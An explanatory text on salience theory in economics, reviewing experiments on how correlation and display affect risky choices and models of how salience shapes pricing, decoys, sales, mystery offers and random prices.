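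The theory doesn't need this defence when the lotteries are independent. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster prove that, in the smooth version, a salient thinker always prefers a lottery that dominates an independent alternative. Comparing a lottery with an independent copy of itself shows why. Every state (x, y) has a mirror state (y, x) with the same probability and salience, so the thinker is indifferent between the two lotteries. Improving one of them then makes the thinker prefer it. Bordalo and colleagues report that choices between independent lotteries also respect dominance in the rank-based version.

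### Experiments that found correlation effects

Bordalo and colleagues tested the prediction with Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais paradox, in which both lotteries have a 66% chance of paying a common amount z. They used a table to show participants that both lotteries would pay z in the same state:

| Probability | 1% | 33% | 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier lottery | 0 | 2,500 | z |
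| Safer lottery | 2,400 | 2,400 | z |

A salient thinker ignores the shared state when comparing the lotteries, so she should choose the same lottery whether z is 0 or 2,400. In the experiment, 80% of participants chose the same lottery both times, mostly the safer one, and the rest showed no clear pattern. When Bordalo and colleagues described the lotteries as independent, 35% of participants switched in the direction of the paradox. The result held when they described the correlation in words, changed the payoffs, or replaced the lotteries with uncertain real-world events.

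They also point to an older result from Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to choose between two lotteries in a game that had a 75% chance of ending without a prize before either lottery was played. The overall chances of winning were as low as in the standard common-ratio problem, but people did not switch to the riskier lottery as they usually do. A salient thinker ignores the state in which the game ends early, because both lotteries pay nothing in it.

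In 2018, Cary Frydman and Milica Mormann tested three levels of correlation: independence, the maximum positive correlation, and one in between. The frequency of the Allais paradox varied with the correlation, as salience theory predicts. They also found that showing participants a lottery they could not choose changed how they evaluated the available ones. Salience theory can explain this effect, but regret theory cannot, because people cannot regret passing up an option that was unavailable. However, when Frydman and Mormann fitted the salience model to each participant separately, only about half appeared to overweight salient states.

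Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, examined these differences between people more closely. They recruited 283 participants in Lausanne, mostly students, and paid them according to their choices. Every participant faced the same lotteries with independent and with correlated payoffs. The Allais paradox appeared in 28.3% of possible cases when payoffs were independent and 16.9% when they were correlated. The reverse pattern, which no theory predicts, was equally common in both conditions. After subtracting it as noise, Bruhin and colleagues found the paradox more than twice as often with independent payoffs.

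That result supports salience theory only in part, because the theory predicts no Allais paradoxes with correlated payoffs, whereas prospect theory predicts them in both conditions. Bruhin and colleagues concluded that different people follow different theories. Their statistical model classed 38% of participants as following prospect theory, 34% as following salience theory and 28% as following expected utility theory. As a check, they looked at choices not used in the classification and found that the salience theory group showed about one and a half times as many preference reversals as the other participants.

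Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster used Mao pairs instead. They offered 79 students in Düsseldorf three strongly skewed pairs and three mildly skewed ones, each under both negative and positive correlation. After a referee asked for a replication, they registered the plan for it in *Salience and Relative Skewness* (2018) and then ran it with 113 new students.

For the mildly skewed pairs, the share of students who chose the positively skewed lottery was 13.5 percentage points lower under positive correlation in the initial experiment, and 12.1 points lower in the replication. For the strongly skewed pairs, more than 90% chose the positively skewed lottery under both correlations. Salience theory predicts this pattern. Of the 192 students in the two experiments, 115 never switched in the direction opposite to the prediction. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster consider their estimate conservative, since students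 who noticed that the same two lotteries had reappeared might have tried to be consistent.

### Counting the columns

All these experiments changed how many columns each prize fills in the table of states, as well as the correlation. Take an Allais choice between a 33% chance of 125 and a 34% chance of 120. If the correlation is as positive as possible, the table has three columns, with the riskier lottery's prize in one and the safer lottery's prize in two. If the lotteries are independent, the table has four columns, and each prize appears in two. Someone who judged a prize partly by how many columns it fills would therefore find the riskier lottery more attractive in the independent version, which is the same shift that salience theory predicts.

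Economists call this an event-splitting effect, a change in choice caused only by displaying one outcome as several separate events. The same effect had already undermined evidence for regret theory. Several experiments in the 1980s seemed to confirm that theory's predictions about correlation, but when Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden repeated the test in 1993 and controlled for event-splitting, the correlation effects became much weaker and were no longer statistically significant.

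Salience theory cannot explain event-splitting effects as another kind of salience, because splitting a state does not change the model's weights. A person whose choice depends on the number of columns therefore violates the theory.

Bordalo and colleagues support their account of correlation with a 2010 study by Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt, in which the Allais paradox subsided when the common payoff was listed separately in each lottery. But listing a payoff separately also changes the display. Bruhin and colleagues always showed some participants a table of joint payoffs, and for them the paradox was 1.6 times as common with independent payoffs as with correlated ones. The other participants saw correlated lotteries in a table and independent lotteries side by side, as in most experiments, and for them the ratio was 2.8. The effect was larger where the display changed more, though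 even the first group's table gained a column when the payoffs became independent.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's experiment showed the negatively correlated lotteries in two columns and the positively correlated ones in three. The extra column repeated the negatively skewed lottery's higher payoff and the positively skewed lottery's lower one. Students who counted columns would therefore find the positively skewed lottery less attractive under positive correlation, which is also what their choices suggested.

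### Holding the display fixed

Loewenfeld and Zheng set out to separate the two explanations with 296 students at Renmin University in Beijing in March 2021. For 149 of them, the number of columns changed along with the correlation, as in the earlier studies. The other 147 always saw the same number of columns, with the same probabilities. For the choice between 125 and 120, with a common payoff of zero, their tables had five columns:

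| Probability | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier lottery | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer lottery, positively correlated | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Safer lottery, independent | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The two versions differ only in the position of the safer lottery's payoffs. Its prize appears in three columns in both, so counting columns gives no reason to switch. A salient thinker has a reason to switch because in the independent version there is a 22% chance that the riskier lottery pays 125 while the safer one pays nothing.

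Loewenfeld and Zheng used three sets of lotteries to measure how much more often the Allais paradox occurred, net of the reverse pattern, when the lotteries were independent. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Riskier lottery against safer lottery | Correlation effect with the display fixed | Additional effect of event-splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 125 against 34% chance of 120, otherwise 0 | +10.9 | +34.8 |
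| 25% chance of 95 against 30% chance of 76, otherwise 5 | −1.4 | +25.5 |
| 30% chance of 145 against 40% chance of 104, otherwise 22 | −13.6 | +41.8 |
| All three sets | −1.4 | +34.0 |

The average correlation effect is close to zero, with a margin of error from about −7 to +4 points. This is consistent with a small effect in the predicted direction, but not with one anywhere near the 34 points due to event-splitting.

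The average effect across the three sets of lotteries is the figure to trust most, because Loewenfeld and Zheng had planned to analyse the sets together and separated them only after seeing how much they differed. The lotteries paying 125 and 120, which are closest to Kahneman and Tversky's, showed a significant effect in the direction salience theory predicts. But the lotteries paying 145 and 104 showed a slightly larger significant effect in the opposite direction. The theory could accommodate no effect there, since at δ = 0.7 a salient thinker with linear utility narrowly takes the 145 lottery whether the payoffs are correlated or independent. At no value of δ would she switch in the direction the students did.

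The results for Mao pairs are messier. When the number of columns changed with the correlation, subjects chose the positively skewed lottery in mildly skewed pairs 56% of the time under positive correlation and 42% of the time under negative correlation. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster had found the opposite effect. When the number of columns was fixed at three, the shares were 53% and 51%, which did not differ significantly. In the strongly skewed pairs, the shares hardly changed with the correlation in either group.

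Loewenfeld and Zheng were surprised that they did not reproduce the original result. Their experiment was in China instead of Germany, included 35 choices instead of 12, and displayed the probability of each column, but they doubt that any of these differences explains the failure. Their result is also hard to explain by event-splitting. Counting columns predicts the result that Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster found in Düsseldorf, so something else must have moved the Beijing students' choices in the other direction.

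Loewenfeld and Zheng summarise two other versions of the same test, both run in 2021. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster repeated their own experiment after an exchange with Loewenfeld and Zheng, while Christoph Ostermair worked independently. Both teams reproduced the original result when the number of columns changed with the correlation. With the number of columns fixed, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster found no consistent correlation effect, and Ostermair found a significant effect in the opposite direction to the one salience theory predicts. A matching entry in a trial registry, *Investigating the empirical validity of salience theory while controlling for display*, describes two online experiments in July 2021, the first of which also repeated Frydman and Mormann's study.

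The three teams disagree about what happens when the display changes, but none of them finds the predicted correlation effect when the display stays fixed. The complexity of a five-column table is unlikely to explain the missing effect, because the fixed display for Mao pairs had only three columns.

Ostermair tested the Allais paradox again in 2022, using events whose probabilities participants had to judge for themselves. Event-splitting still affected their choices, so the effect is less likely to come only from misreading a table of percentages. Nobody has yet established the cause. In most of these experiments, splitting an event changes both the number of columns and the probabilities printed above them, and Loewenfeld and Zheng leave separating the two to later work.

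### Effects in the opposite direction

A newer study by Loewenfeld and Zheng, *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), suggests that correlation does matter to some people, but in the opposite way from salience theory's prediction. Loewenfeld's doctoral thesis, *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (2024), has the fullest summary. The experiments use pairs of lotteries with the same payoffs and odds, like A and B in the example with three results, so a systematic preference between them indicates that correlation matters.

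In that example, A is $20 ahead on one result and B is $10 ahead on each of the other two. If one large gap counts for more than two small ones, a person chooses A, as salience theory and regret theory predict. If it counts for less, she chooses B. If gaps count in proportion to their size, she is indifferent. Loewenfeld and Zheng show that preferences in Lanzani's framework fall into three classes, and they designed their task to sort participants among them.

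In several experiments, participants chose lotteries like B more often overall. A consistent minority produced this pattern, and the correlation did not affect most participants' choices. When Loewenfeld and Zheng grouped participants by their choices, no group behaved as salience theory or regret theory predicts.

Bordalo and colleagues' editing assumption doesn't reconcile the theory with these choices. If people recognised the two lotteries as rearrangements of each other and discarded one at random, their choices would split evenly instead of favouring B.

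The finding also casts doubt on Bruhin and colleagues' classification of 34% of participants as salient thinkers. They assumed that there were three types, one for each theory, and assigned each person to the type that fitted best. People who responded to the changing display would have looked like salient thinkers. This group had more preference reversals, which is some evidence that the label captures more than a response to the display, but it doesn't show that these people compare payoffs state by state.

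The reversed effect has at least two possible explanations, which Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024) describe in *Correlation sensitivity*, the registration of a laboratory experiment they ran in October 2024. People may become less sensitive to each extra dollar as the gap between two payoffs grows, so that two gaps of $10 together feel larger than one gap of $20. Or they may prefer whichever lottery is more likely to pay more than the other, which is known as probability dominance. Lottery B pays more than A in two of the three results, so both explanations favour B.

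The thesis also reports that correlation affected choices both when people deliberately compared the payoffs in each state and when the layout merely led them to do so, with a somewhat stronger effect when the comparison was deliberate. This is a problem for the psychology of salience theory as well as its predictions, because people who made the comparisons the theory describes chose the opposite of what it predicts.

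### Which parts of the theory need correlation

If people don't respond to correlation as predicted, salience theory loses its account of how they choose between two gambles, and relative skewness explains nothing that ordinary skewness doesn't. The theory's explanation of the common-consequence paradox also loses its main support. That explanation relies on people imagining that one lottery wins while the other loses, and the most distinctive evidence for it was that the paradox disappeared when both lotteries paid the common amount in the same state. The disappearance may be real, but a change in how the lotteries were displayed can explain much or all of it.

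The same doubt applies to the derivation of the common-ratio paradox, because it also weights the joint outcomes of two independent gambles. It also applies to the interpretation of Cosemans and Frehen's results on American stocks, which assumes that investors compare each stock's return with the market's return on the same day. Cosemans and Frehen's salience score might still predict returns for some other reason. Investors may also make comparisons that students in a laboratory do not, but the laboratory evidence no longer gives much reason to expect that they do.

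Some research that seems to test salience theory doesn't test whether correlation matters. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), which compares several rules for choosing between lotteries, treats all pairs as independent and calls this the standard convention. It notes that the salience and regret rules would lead to different choices in some cases if the payoffs were paired differently. A good fit to such data can't show that people compare payoffs state by state.

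The experiments on correlation neither support nor contradict salience theory's predictions about choices between a gamble and a sure amount, because these choices have no correlation to vary. The predictions about lottery tickets, insurance, the fourfold pattern and rising stakes are all of this kind, and Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's proofs about certainty equivalents also concern such choices. But the experiments remove the strongest reason for preferring salience theory's explanation of these choices to prospect theory's, which was the evidence on relative skewness that prospect theory could not explain.

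A model could keep the idea of contrast without comparing payoffs state by state. For example, it could measure how far each payoff lies from the alternative's average payoff. Such a model would agree with salience theory whenever the alternative is a sure amount, and would ignore correlation when the alternative is another gamble. It would also lose the link to Lanzani's axioms and need a new explanation for the Allais paradoxes.

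For a seller, the distinction matters most when a buyer compares two risky offers, such as rival prize draws. A buyer deciding whether to accept a random price or walk away compares a gamble to a certain payoff of zero, so the doubts about correlation do not apply.

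## Pricing when either price or quality stands out

Most purchases involve no gamble. A shopper choosing between two bottles of wine knows the price and rough quality of each, so she has no states to compare. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer extended their theory to such choices in *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013) by replacing states with attributes. In the simplest case, a good has two attributes, price and quality, and the buyer gives extra weight to whichever stands out more. Neither the evidence on lottery tickets nor the doubts about correlated gambles apply to this version, so it needs its own evidence.

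### The wine shop and the restaurant

Let q be a good's quality, measured in dollars by what it is worth to the buyer, and let p be its price. Without distortion she values the purchase at q − p. A salient thinker first compares each attribute with its average over the options she is considering. The 2013 paper drops the constant a from the example salience function, leaving |x − y| / (x + y), so only proportional differences matter. A price of $20 against an average of $15 is exactly as salient as $200 against $150. Her valuation is then

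2/(1 + δ) × (q − δp) if quality is more salient than price,

2/(1 + δ) × (δq − p) if price is more salient than quality,

and q − p if they tie. The factor in front makes the two weights add up to 2, as they do without distortion.

In Bordalo and colleagues' example, a shop sells a French syrah for $20 and an Australian shiraz for $10. The syrah is worth $30 to the buyer and the shiraz is worth $20. A restaurant charges $40 more for each. The last column gives her valuations at δ = 0.7.

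| Wine | Price | Quality against the average | Price against the average | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrah, shop | $20 | 20% above | 33% above | $1.18 |
| Shiraz, shop | $10 | 20% below | 33% below | $4.71 |
| Syrah, restaurant | $60 | 20% above | 9% above | −$14.12 |
| Shiraz, restaurant | $50 | 20% below | 9% below | −$17.65 |

The buyer chooses the shiraz in the shop and the syrah in the restaurant, although the syrah costs $10 more in both places. When one of two goods is better and more expensive, its quality stands out if it offers more quality per dollar than the other, and its price stands out if it offers less.

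Neither wine is worth its restaurant price, and the negative numbers mean that at δ = 0.7 she would rather order water. (She would pay $60 for the syrah only if δ were below 0.5.) More generally, if two goods leave an undistorted buyer equally well off, the better one offers more quality per dollar only when both cost more than they are worth. The switch can still happen at prices worth paying if the better wine is worth slightly more, net of its price, than the other. If the syrah is worth $70 and the shiraz $57, she again chooses the shiraz in the shop and the syrah in the restaurant, where the syrah is now worth $10 more than its price. An undistorted buyer would choose the syrah in both places.

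The same reasoning explains Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people are more willing to travel ten minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator than to save $5 on a $125 jacket.

### Decoys

Salience does not distort how a buyer values a single good offered alone. If the only alternative is to buy nothing, the average quality is q/2 and the average price is p/2. Each attribute is twice its average at any price, so the two are equally salient and the buyer will pay up to q. A seller who posts one price for one good therefore earns no more from her than from a standard buyer. (This argument doesn't cover random prices, because they reintroduce states.) To earn more from attribute salience, the seller has to change what she compares the good with.

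He can do that by adding a good that nobody will buy. Suppose the wine shop adds a third bottle that is worth $30 to the buyer, like the syrah, but costs $30. The average price rises from $15 to $20, and the average quality from $25 to about $26.67. The syrah now has an average price and above-average quality, so its quality stands out. At δ = 0.7, her valuation of it rises from $1.18 to $18.82. The shiraz stays at $4.71, so she buys the syrah.

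Marketing researchers call this a decoy effect. The decoy need not be worse than the good whose sales it raises. When people choose between a good toaster at $20 and a somewhat better one at $30, most take the cheaper one. When a marginally better toaster at $50 is added, people switch to the $30 one. The retailer Williams-Sonoma seems to have produced the same effect with bread makers. Sales of its existing model rose after it introduced a larger, more expensive one, as Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) recount in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*.

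Salience theory predicts that decoys mostly help expensive goods. A poor-value decoy lowers the quality per dollar of the average option. This makes the expensive good's quality stand out, and cannot also make its price stand out. So if a buyer already prefers the expensive good for its quality, no poor-value decoy will move her to the cheap one. Bordalo and colleagues cite a 1995 survey of decoy studies by Heath and Chatterjee that found this asymmetry. The finding is good evidence for salience theory over theories based on loss aversion, which predict a pull towards the middle from either side.

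The size of the effect is much less certain. Her valuation jumps by nearly $18 because of the ranking, the feature Kontek criticised in the model of risky choice. The 2013 paper acknowledges that a rank-based buyer can value a good more after it gets worse, and shows that a continuous version removes this problem under general conditions while keeping the main results. A shop could rely on the model to predict the direction of a decoy's effect, but not to set a price.

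### Expected prices and misleading sales

Shoppers also remember what things usually cost. Bordalo and colleagues allow for this by adding each good at its expected price to the set that determines the averages. If the diner expects wines at $60 and $50 and finds those prices, nothing changes. If both prices are more than $15 higher than she expected, the price of the syrah stands out and she switches to the shiraz. High prices make her less sensitive to price if she expected them and more sensitive if she didn't. This fits Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro's finding that when all grades of petrol become more expensive, drivers switch to lower grades more than the loss of income can easily explain.

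Expectations also affect how much she will pay for a single good. Take a cold beer that is worth $4 to a sunbather with δ = 0.7:

| Price she expects | Most she will pay |
|---|---|
| Up to $2.80 | $2.80 |
| $2.80 to $5.71 | The price she expects |
| $5.71 to $20 | $5.71 |
| Above $20 | $2.80 |

This reproduces Richard Thaler's result that people would pay more for the same beer from a resort than from a corner shop. Thaler's explanation was that people take a separate pleasure in getting a good deal, but that does not imply the prediction in the last row, that a buyer who expects an outrageous price thinks mainly about price and refuses even a fair offer.

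A shop can exploit this by inflating its regular price. Suppose a coat is worth $100 to the buyer and no other shop sells it. The shop charges $200 on 5% of days and holds a "sale" at $140 on the rest. The buyer knows this pattern, so she expects to pay $143 on average. On a sale day, the coat's quality is 50% above the average of her three reference options (the coat at $140, the coat at $143 and buying nothing), and its price is 48% above. Quality therefore stands out slightly more than price, and she pays $140 for a coat worth $100 to her, even though she is not mistaken about any fact.

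Bordalo and colleagues prove that the sale price can go as high as q/δ, here about $143. But the shop sells nothing on days when it charges the regular price. If customers don't come back, a sale price of $140 earns 0.95 × $140 = $133 per visitor when the sale runs 95% of the time, and only $70 when it runs half the time. The scheme earns more than a constant price of $100 only if the sale runs more than a share δ (70%) of the time. This condition fits shops that nearly always have a sale on. American department stores made over 60% of their 1988 sales volume during sales events, and Pennsylvania's consumer protection bureau has successfully pursued retailers for advertising misleading sale prices.

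In the model, an inflated regular price, like a decoy, can move buyers to a shop's better good but not to its cheaper one. It also fails for standard goods that many shops sell, such as metro tickets, because quality is the same everywhere while prices vary, which makes price stand out. If every seller doubles its regular price and holds a sale half the time, five sellers are enough to make buyers focus on price, and they then pay less than the good is worth to them.

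### When firms compete for attention

*Competition for Attention* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2016) studies two firms that sell to identical salient thinkers, each of whom buys one unit from one firm. Because buyers compare the two products, a firm that cuts its price also changes how they see its rival's product. A cut by the low-quality firm makes buyers notice the rival's high price, while a cut by the high-quality firm makes them notice the rival's poor quality.

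Suppose first that the products are fixed. One firm's product is worth $60 to buyers and costs $20 to make, and the other's is worth $50 and costs $12. With standard buyers, the better product wins because it creates $40 of value over its cost instead of $38, and its maker can charge $22. With salient thinkers, the product with more quality per dollar of cost wins, provided the two are close enough in value over cost for salience to decide the choice. That ratio is about 4.2 (50/12) for the cheaper product and 3 (60/20) for the better one. The cheaper product's maker therefore takes the whole market at $13, and buyers focus on price.

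If both costs rise by $30, the better product has the higher ratio of quality to cost (60/50 = 1.2, compared with 50/42, or about 1.19), so it wins the market and buyers focus on quality. With standard buyers, its maker could charge $52. With salience, charging more than $50.40 would make the product's price more salient than its quality, and the maker would lose the market. Salience can raise or lower the winner's profit, depending on the numbers.

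When firms also choose quality, the outcome depends on whether an extra unit of quality costs more or less than the average unit. If it costs more, a firm that trims quality saves a lot of money, can cut its price by a larger percentage than its quality, and so makes the low price stand out. If it costs less, a firm gains by adding quality. Suppose that making a product of quality q costs F + cq²/2, where F is a base cost that doesn't depend on quality. A firm serving standard buyers would choose q = 1/c whatever F is. With salient thinkers, the equilibrium quality is

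δ/c if F × c is below δ²/2,

√(2F/c) if F × c is between δ²/2 and 1/(2δ²),

1/(δc) if F × c is above 1/(2δ²).

With c = 0.01 and δ = 0.7, this gives:

| Base cost F | Quality for standard buyers | Quality for salient thinkers | Price to salient thinkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 70 | $34.50 |
| $30 | 100 | 77 | $60 |
| $50 | 100 | 100 | $100 |
| $80 | 100 | 126 | $160 |

In each case the two firms end up with identical products, sell at cost and make no profit. Price and quality are equally salient, so buyers value the product correctly, but it has the wrong level of quality. In the first two rows, a firm that offered better quality at a higher price would draw attention to the price. Bordalo and colleagues call this equilibrium price-salient and give fast food and budget airlines as examples. In the last row, a firm that cut quality and price would draw attention to the poorer quality.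 They call this equilibrium quality-salient and give fashion and business-class seats as examples.

The last row has the same problem as the restaurant wine. Its product costs $160 and is worth about $126. In this model, firms provide too much quality only when F is above 1/(2c), here $50, and above that point even the best product costs more to make than buyers think it is worth. Buyers who could walk away would do so, but the paper rules this out by assuming that everyone buys something. The result on cheap, low-quality products doesn't depend on this assumption in the same way, so it is much sounder.

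The model offers an explanation for sudden changes in a market. Suppose firms start with equal costs, and one finds a cheaper way to produce quality, which lowers its c. If its c falls by more than half, the firm raises both quality and price and takes the market. If c falls by less and the base cost is low, the firm keeps its quality unchanged, because buyers would notice the higher price more than the improvement. Bordalo and colleagues interpret Starbucks's arrival in the American coffee market as an example of the first case. They apply the same idea to investors who compare return with risk. An extra half a percentage point of return stands out more when safe assets pay 1% than when they pay 6%, so low interest rates should encourage banks to sell riskier products. Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée found that European banks' retail products promised particularly high returns when interest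 rates were low.

*Price Salience and Product Choice*, by Blake, Moshary and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It found that making the full purchase price salient to shoppers reduced both how much they bought and the quality of what they bought. The move to lower quality accounted for at least 28% of the fall in revenue. The model predicts this response when attention shifts to price. However, the price stood out because of how it was displayed on the screen, not how it compared with other products, so the result supports the model's predictions about the effects of attention more than its rule for what attracts attention.

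### Selling a mystery upgrade

A hotel with standard and better rooms can sell a third product without building more rooms, by telling guests which type they will get only after they have paid. Marketing researchers call this probabilistic selling. Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Selling for Vertically Differentiated Products with Salient Thinkers*, point out that earlier work had overlooked how such an offer changes the product line, and therefore the context in which buyers judge the other products.

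To illustrate the 2013 formula, suppose a standard room is worth $100 to a guest and costs her $50, while a better room is worth $130 and costs $75. An undistorted guest would take the better room, which leaves her $55 ahead instead of $50. For a salient thinker, the price stands out because the better room costs 50% more but is worth only 30% more, and at δ = 0.7 she takes the standard room.

The hotel now adds a mystery room at $70. The guest knows she has a 20% chance of getting the better room and otherwise gets the standard one, so the mystery room is worth $106 on average. Across the three options, the average quality is $112 and the average price is $65. The better room is 16.1% above average in quality and 15.4% above average in price, so its quality now stands out, and she books it for $75. The mystery room is poor value next to it, and she never considers booking it.

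Any overpriced room could serve as the decoy, but the hotel can make a mystery room out of rooms it already has. To earn money from the mystery room directly, the hotel would also need a few guests to book it. The average may be a poor guide to how a salient thinker sees this offer. Under the 2012 model, she would compare the mystery room with the standard one state by state. If she gets the standard room, she has paid $20 extra for nothing. If she gets the better room, she is $10 ahead. The first contrast is both larger and more likely, which makes the mystery room harder to sell, though no worse as a decoy.

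Without salience, the case for such offers is narrow. A lottery between two rooms gives a standard buyer only a mix of what she could already buy, and a low-priced lottery can draw guests away from the better room. *Probabilistic Selling in Quality-Differentiated Markets* (Zhang, Joseph and Subramaniam, 2015) nevertheless finds that these offers can be profitable. *Probabilistic selling in vertically differentiated markets* (He and Rui, 2022) summarises earlier work as finding them profitable only when sellers have limited capacity or buyers are not fully rational, and adds that convex preferences among buyers could be another reason. Zheng and colleagues show that a mystery offer can raise profit by directing salient thinkers' attention to quality, even where a seller facing rational buyers would not use one. *Probabilistic selling in a distribution channel with vertically differentiated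 products* (Chen, Yang and Guo, 2024) models a manufacturer selling through an online retailer, and finds that the retailer offers the mystery product only if some buyers are salient thinkers. These results come from models and don't show that hotels profit from mystery rooms because of salience.

### Vouchers, loss leaders and shopping assistants

A platform that hosts competing sellers can change the comparison for only some buyers. *Platform's Surprise Discounts with Salient Consumers* (2026) models a platform that earns a commission on two sellers' revenue and gives a fixed-value voucher to a random share of visitors. The sellers have the same costs but different quality, and buyers differ in how much they care about quality.

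Without vouchers, price always ends up standing out in this market. If quality stood out, the better product would offer more quality per dollar, and anyone willing to buy the worse one would prefer the better one. The low-quality seller would have no customers, so it cuts its price until price stands out. Both sellers and the platform then earn less.

A fixed-amount voucher changes the price ratio for the people who receive it. Suppose two hotels charge $100 and $75, and the first is 35% better. At full price it costs 33% more, so quality stands out. With a $10 voucher the prices are $90 and $65, so the better hotel costs 38% more and price stands out. Guests with vouchers mostly choose the cheaper hotel, and the others will pay extra for the better one. The cheaper hotel no longer needs to undercut the better one by as much, and both raise their prices. A 20% discount at both hotels would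 not have this effect, because it leaves the ratio unchanged. The booking platform that funds the vouchers gains only if salience distorts choices enough for the higher commissions to cover their cost.

Germany restricts loss leading, in which a shop sells some goods below cost to attract customers. Its highest court ruled against Wal-Mart's below-cost pricing in 2002, and the country later banned the practice explicitly in food retailing. A common argument for such bans is that loss leading leads to ever lower product quality. In *Loss Leading with Salient Thinkers*, Inderst and Obradovits find that this argument holds in their model only when consumers are salient thinkers. Even then, a ban can backfire by giving shops less reason to stock high-quality products.

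Software that recommends products also affects which products buyers compare. Guo and colleagues distinguish an AI assistant, which shows a shopper the two products that are best for her, from an AI agent, which picks the best one subject to her approval. They find that an accurate assistant can leave some shoppers worse off. Suppose products A, B and C are worth $100, $85 and $40 to a shopper with δ = 0.7. Her usual site sells only A and C, for $50 and $15. Price stands out, but A is so much better that she buys it and gains $50. The assistant then finds B elsewhere for $36, while competition lowers the price of A to $48. It correctly ranks A first and B second. Price stands out again, and she values A's extra $15 of quality at only $10.50, less than the $12 difference in price. She buys B and gains $49, less than before even though A has become cheaper. An agent would have bought A. Using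 an agent removes the distortion, but sellers also adjust their prices in response, and on some platforms those prices rise.

### Does a wider range attract attention?

Two rival theories also let an attribute's weight depend on the other options. In both, the weight depends on the attribute's range, the difference between its highest and lowest values among the options. In Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl's 2013 model of focusing, an attribute gets more weight when its range is wider. In *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2021), it gets less, because a fixed difference looks smaller against a wider range.

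The focusing model predicts a different response to the wine shop's decoy than relative thinking and salience theory do. Adding the $30 bottle doubles the range of prices from $10 to $20, while the range of quality stays at $10. Under focusing, price therefore gets more weight, the syrah's extra $10 seems larger, and the shiraz becomes more attractive. Under relative thinking, the extra $10 seems smaller and the syrah gains, as it does under salience theory. A shop that adds an overpriced bottle to sell more syrah would sell less of it if its customers followed the focusing model.

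Relative thinking and salience theory make different predictions about other changes. If the shop sells only the syrah and the shiraz and raises the price of the syrah from $20 to $25, the range of prices widens. Each dollar then counts for less under relative thinking, but price stands out even more under salience theory because of ordering, and focusing also predicts more weight on price. If both wines instead go up by the same amount, the range stays the same, so relative thinking and focusing predict no change in the weight on price. Salience theory predicts that price becomes less salient because of diminishing sensitivity. Having both ordering and diminishing sensitivity helps salience theory fit more of the evidence, but their opposing effects also make it harder to refute unless the salience function determines which is stronger, as it does under the assumption that only proportions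 matter.

Bordalo and colleagues object that the focusing model predicts too strong a preference for options whose advantages are all in one attribute. They also cite Leonard Savage's example of a buyer who would pay $17,500 for a car with a radio rather than $17,000 for one without, but would not pay $500 for the radio separately. Explaining this behavior requires diminishing sensitivity, which the focusing model lacks.

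Somerville (2020), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, derived predictions on which focusing and relative thinking differ and tested them in a laboratory by varying the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. The choices fitted relative thinking better. Bushong and colleagues' own experiments also supported their model's basic predictions. These results count against focusing as a general account of how people compare prices with quality. They are less informative about salience theory, which often makes the same prediction as relative thinking when a decoy widens the range. Raising only the price of the better good in a choice between two would be a sharper test of salience theory.

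## Selling one good at a random price

A salient thinker whose only alternative is to buy nothing will pay at most v at a posted price, but a seller can earn more from her by making the price random. Gan solved the simplest version of this problem in a paper mostly about prospect theory, to check whether salience theory would lead to similar prices.

### Free or overpriced

The seller knows v and can produce the good at no cost. He chooses a chance of delivery and a random price T, which can't be negative. The buyer commits before the draw. She subtracts the price from the value of the good, so her net payoff z is v − T if she gets the good and −T if she does not, and she compares it with the zero she would have by walking away. In the smooth version of salience theory, she accepts if the average of

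z × σ(z, 0)

is at least zero. Call this product the felt value of z. With the example salience function, a gain of z has a felt value of z²/(z + a), and a loss of the same size has the same felt value with a minus sign. If a = 10, a $100 loss counts as about $91, but a $10 loss counts as only $5 and a $1 loss as 9 cents.

Gan's Proposition 6 assumes that felt value is strictly convex over gains and strictly concave over losses, so that doubling a gain or a loss more than doubles its effect. It also assumes that the curve is no steeper just below zero than just above it. The example function meets both conditions. The best offer is then to deliver the good for certain and charge either nothing or a single price above v.

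The argument works by improving any other offer step by step. If the buyer pays T and gets nothing in some outcome, the seller could instead deliver the good and charge T + v. Her net payoff would still be −T and he would earn v more, so he should always deliver the good.

Suppose the offer includes prices between zero and v. The seller can replace every such price with a draw between zero and v that has the same average. His revenue stays the same, and the buyer likes the offer better because felt value is convex over gains. He can then merge all prices of v or more into one price equal to their average. This again leaves his revenue unchanged and improves the offer for the buyer, because felt value is concave over losses. Only two prices are left, and he can raise the higher one until she is just willing to accept.

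The last part of the condition ensures that this earns more than posting v. For example, let v = 100 and a = 10, and let the seller charge $101 but occasionally give the good away. The buyer feels the $1 overcharge as a loss of 9 cents and a free good as a gain of $91, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it free is enough to make her accept. The seller earns about $100.90 on average.

He can do better with a larger overcharge. For the example function the best offer has a simple formula. (The formula and all the numerical examples of offers in this section are original calculations.) Let

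r = √(a / (2(v + a))).

The high price is then v(1 + 2r)/(1 + r), and average revenue is

v(1 + 2r)² / (1 + 4r + 2r²).

With a = 10, this gives:

| Value of the good | High price | Chance of paying it | Average revenue | Gain over posting v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $13.33 | 85.7% | $11.43 | 14.3% |
| $100 | $117.57 | 89.0% | $104.68 | 4.7% |
| $1,000 | $1,065.73 | 94.6% | $1,007.67 | 0.8% |
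| $10,000 | $10,218.61 | 98.0% | $10,009.16 | 0.1% |

The gain in dollars rises with *v* but never reaches *a*. The value of *a* is therefore very important to the seller, but nobody has measured it well. At the reference value of *a* = 0.1, a random price for the $100 good earns nine cents more than a posted price.

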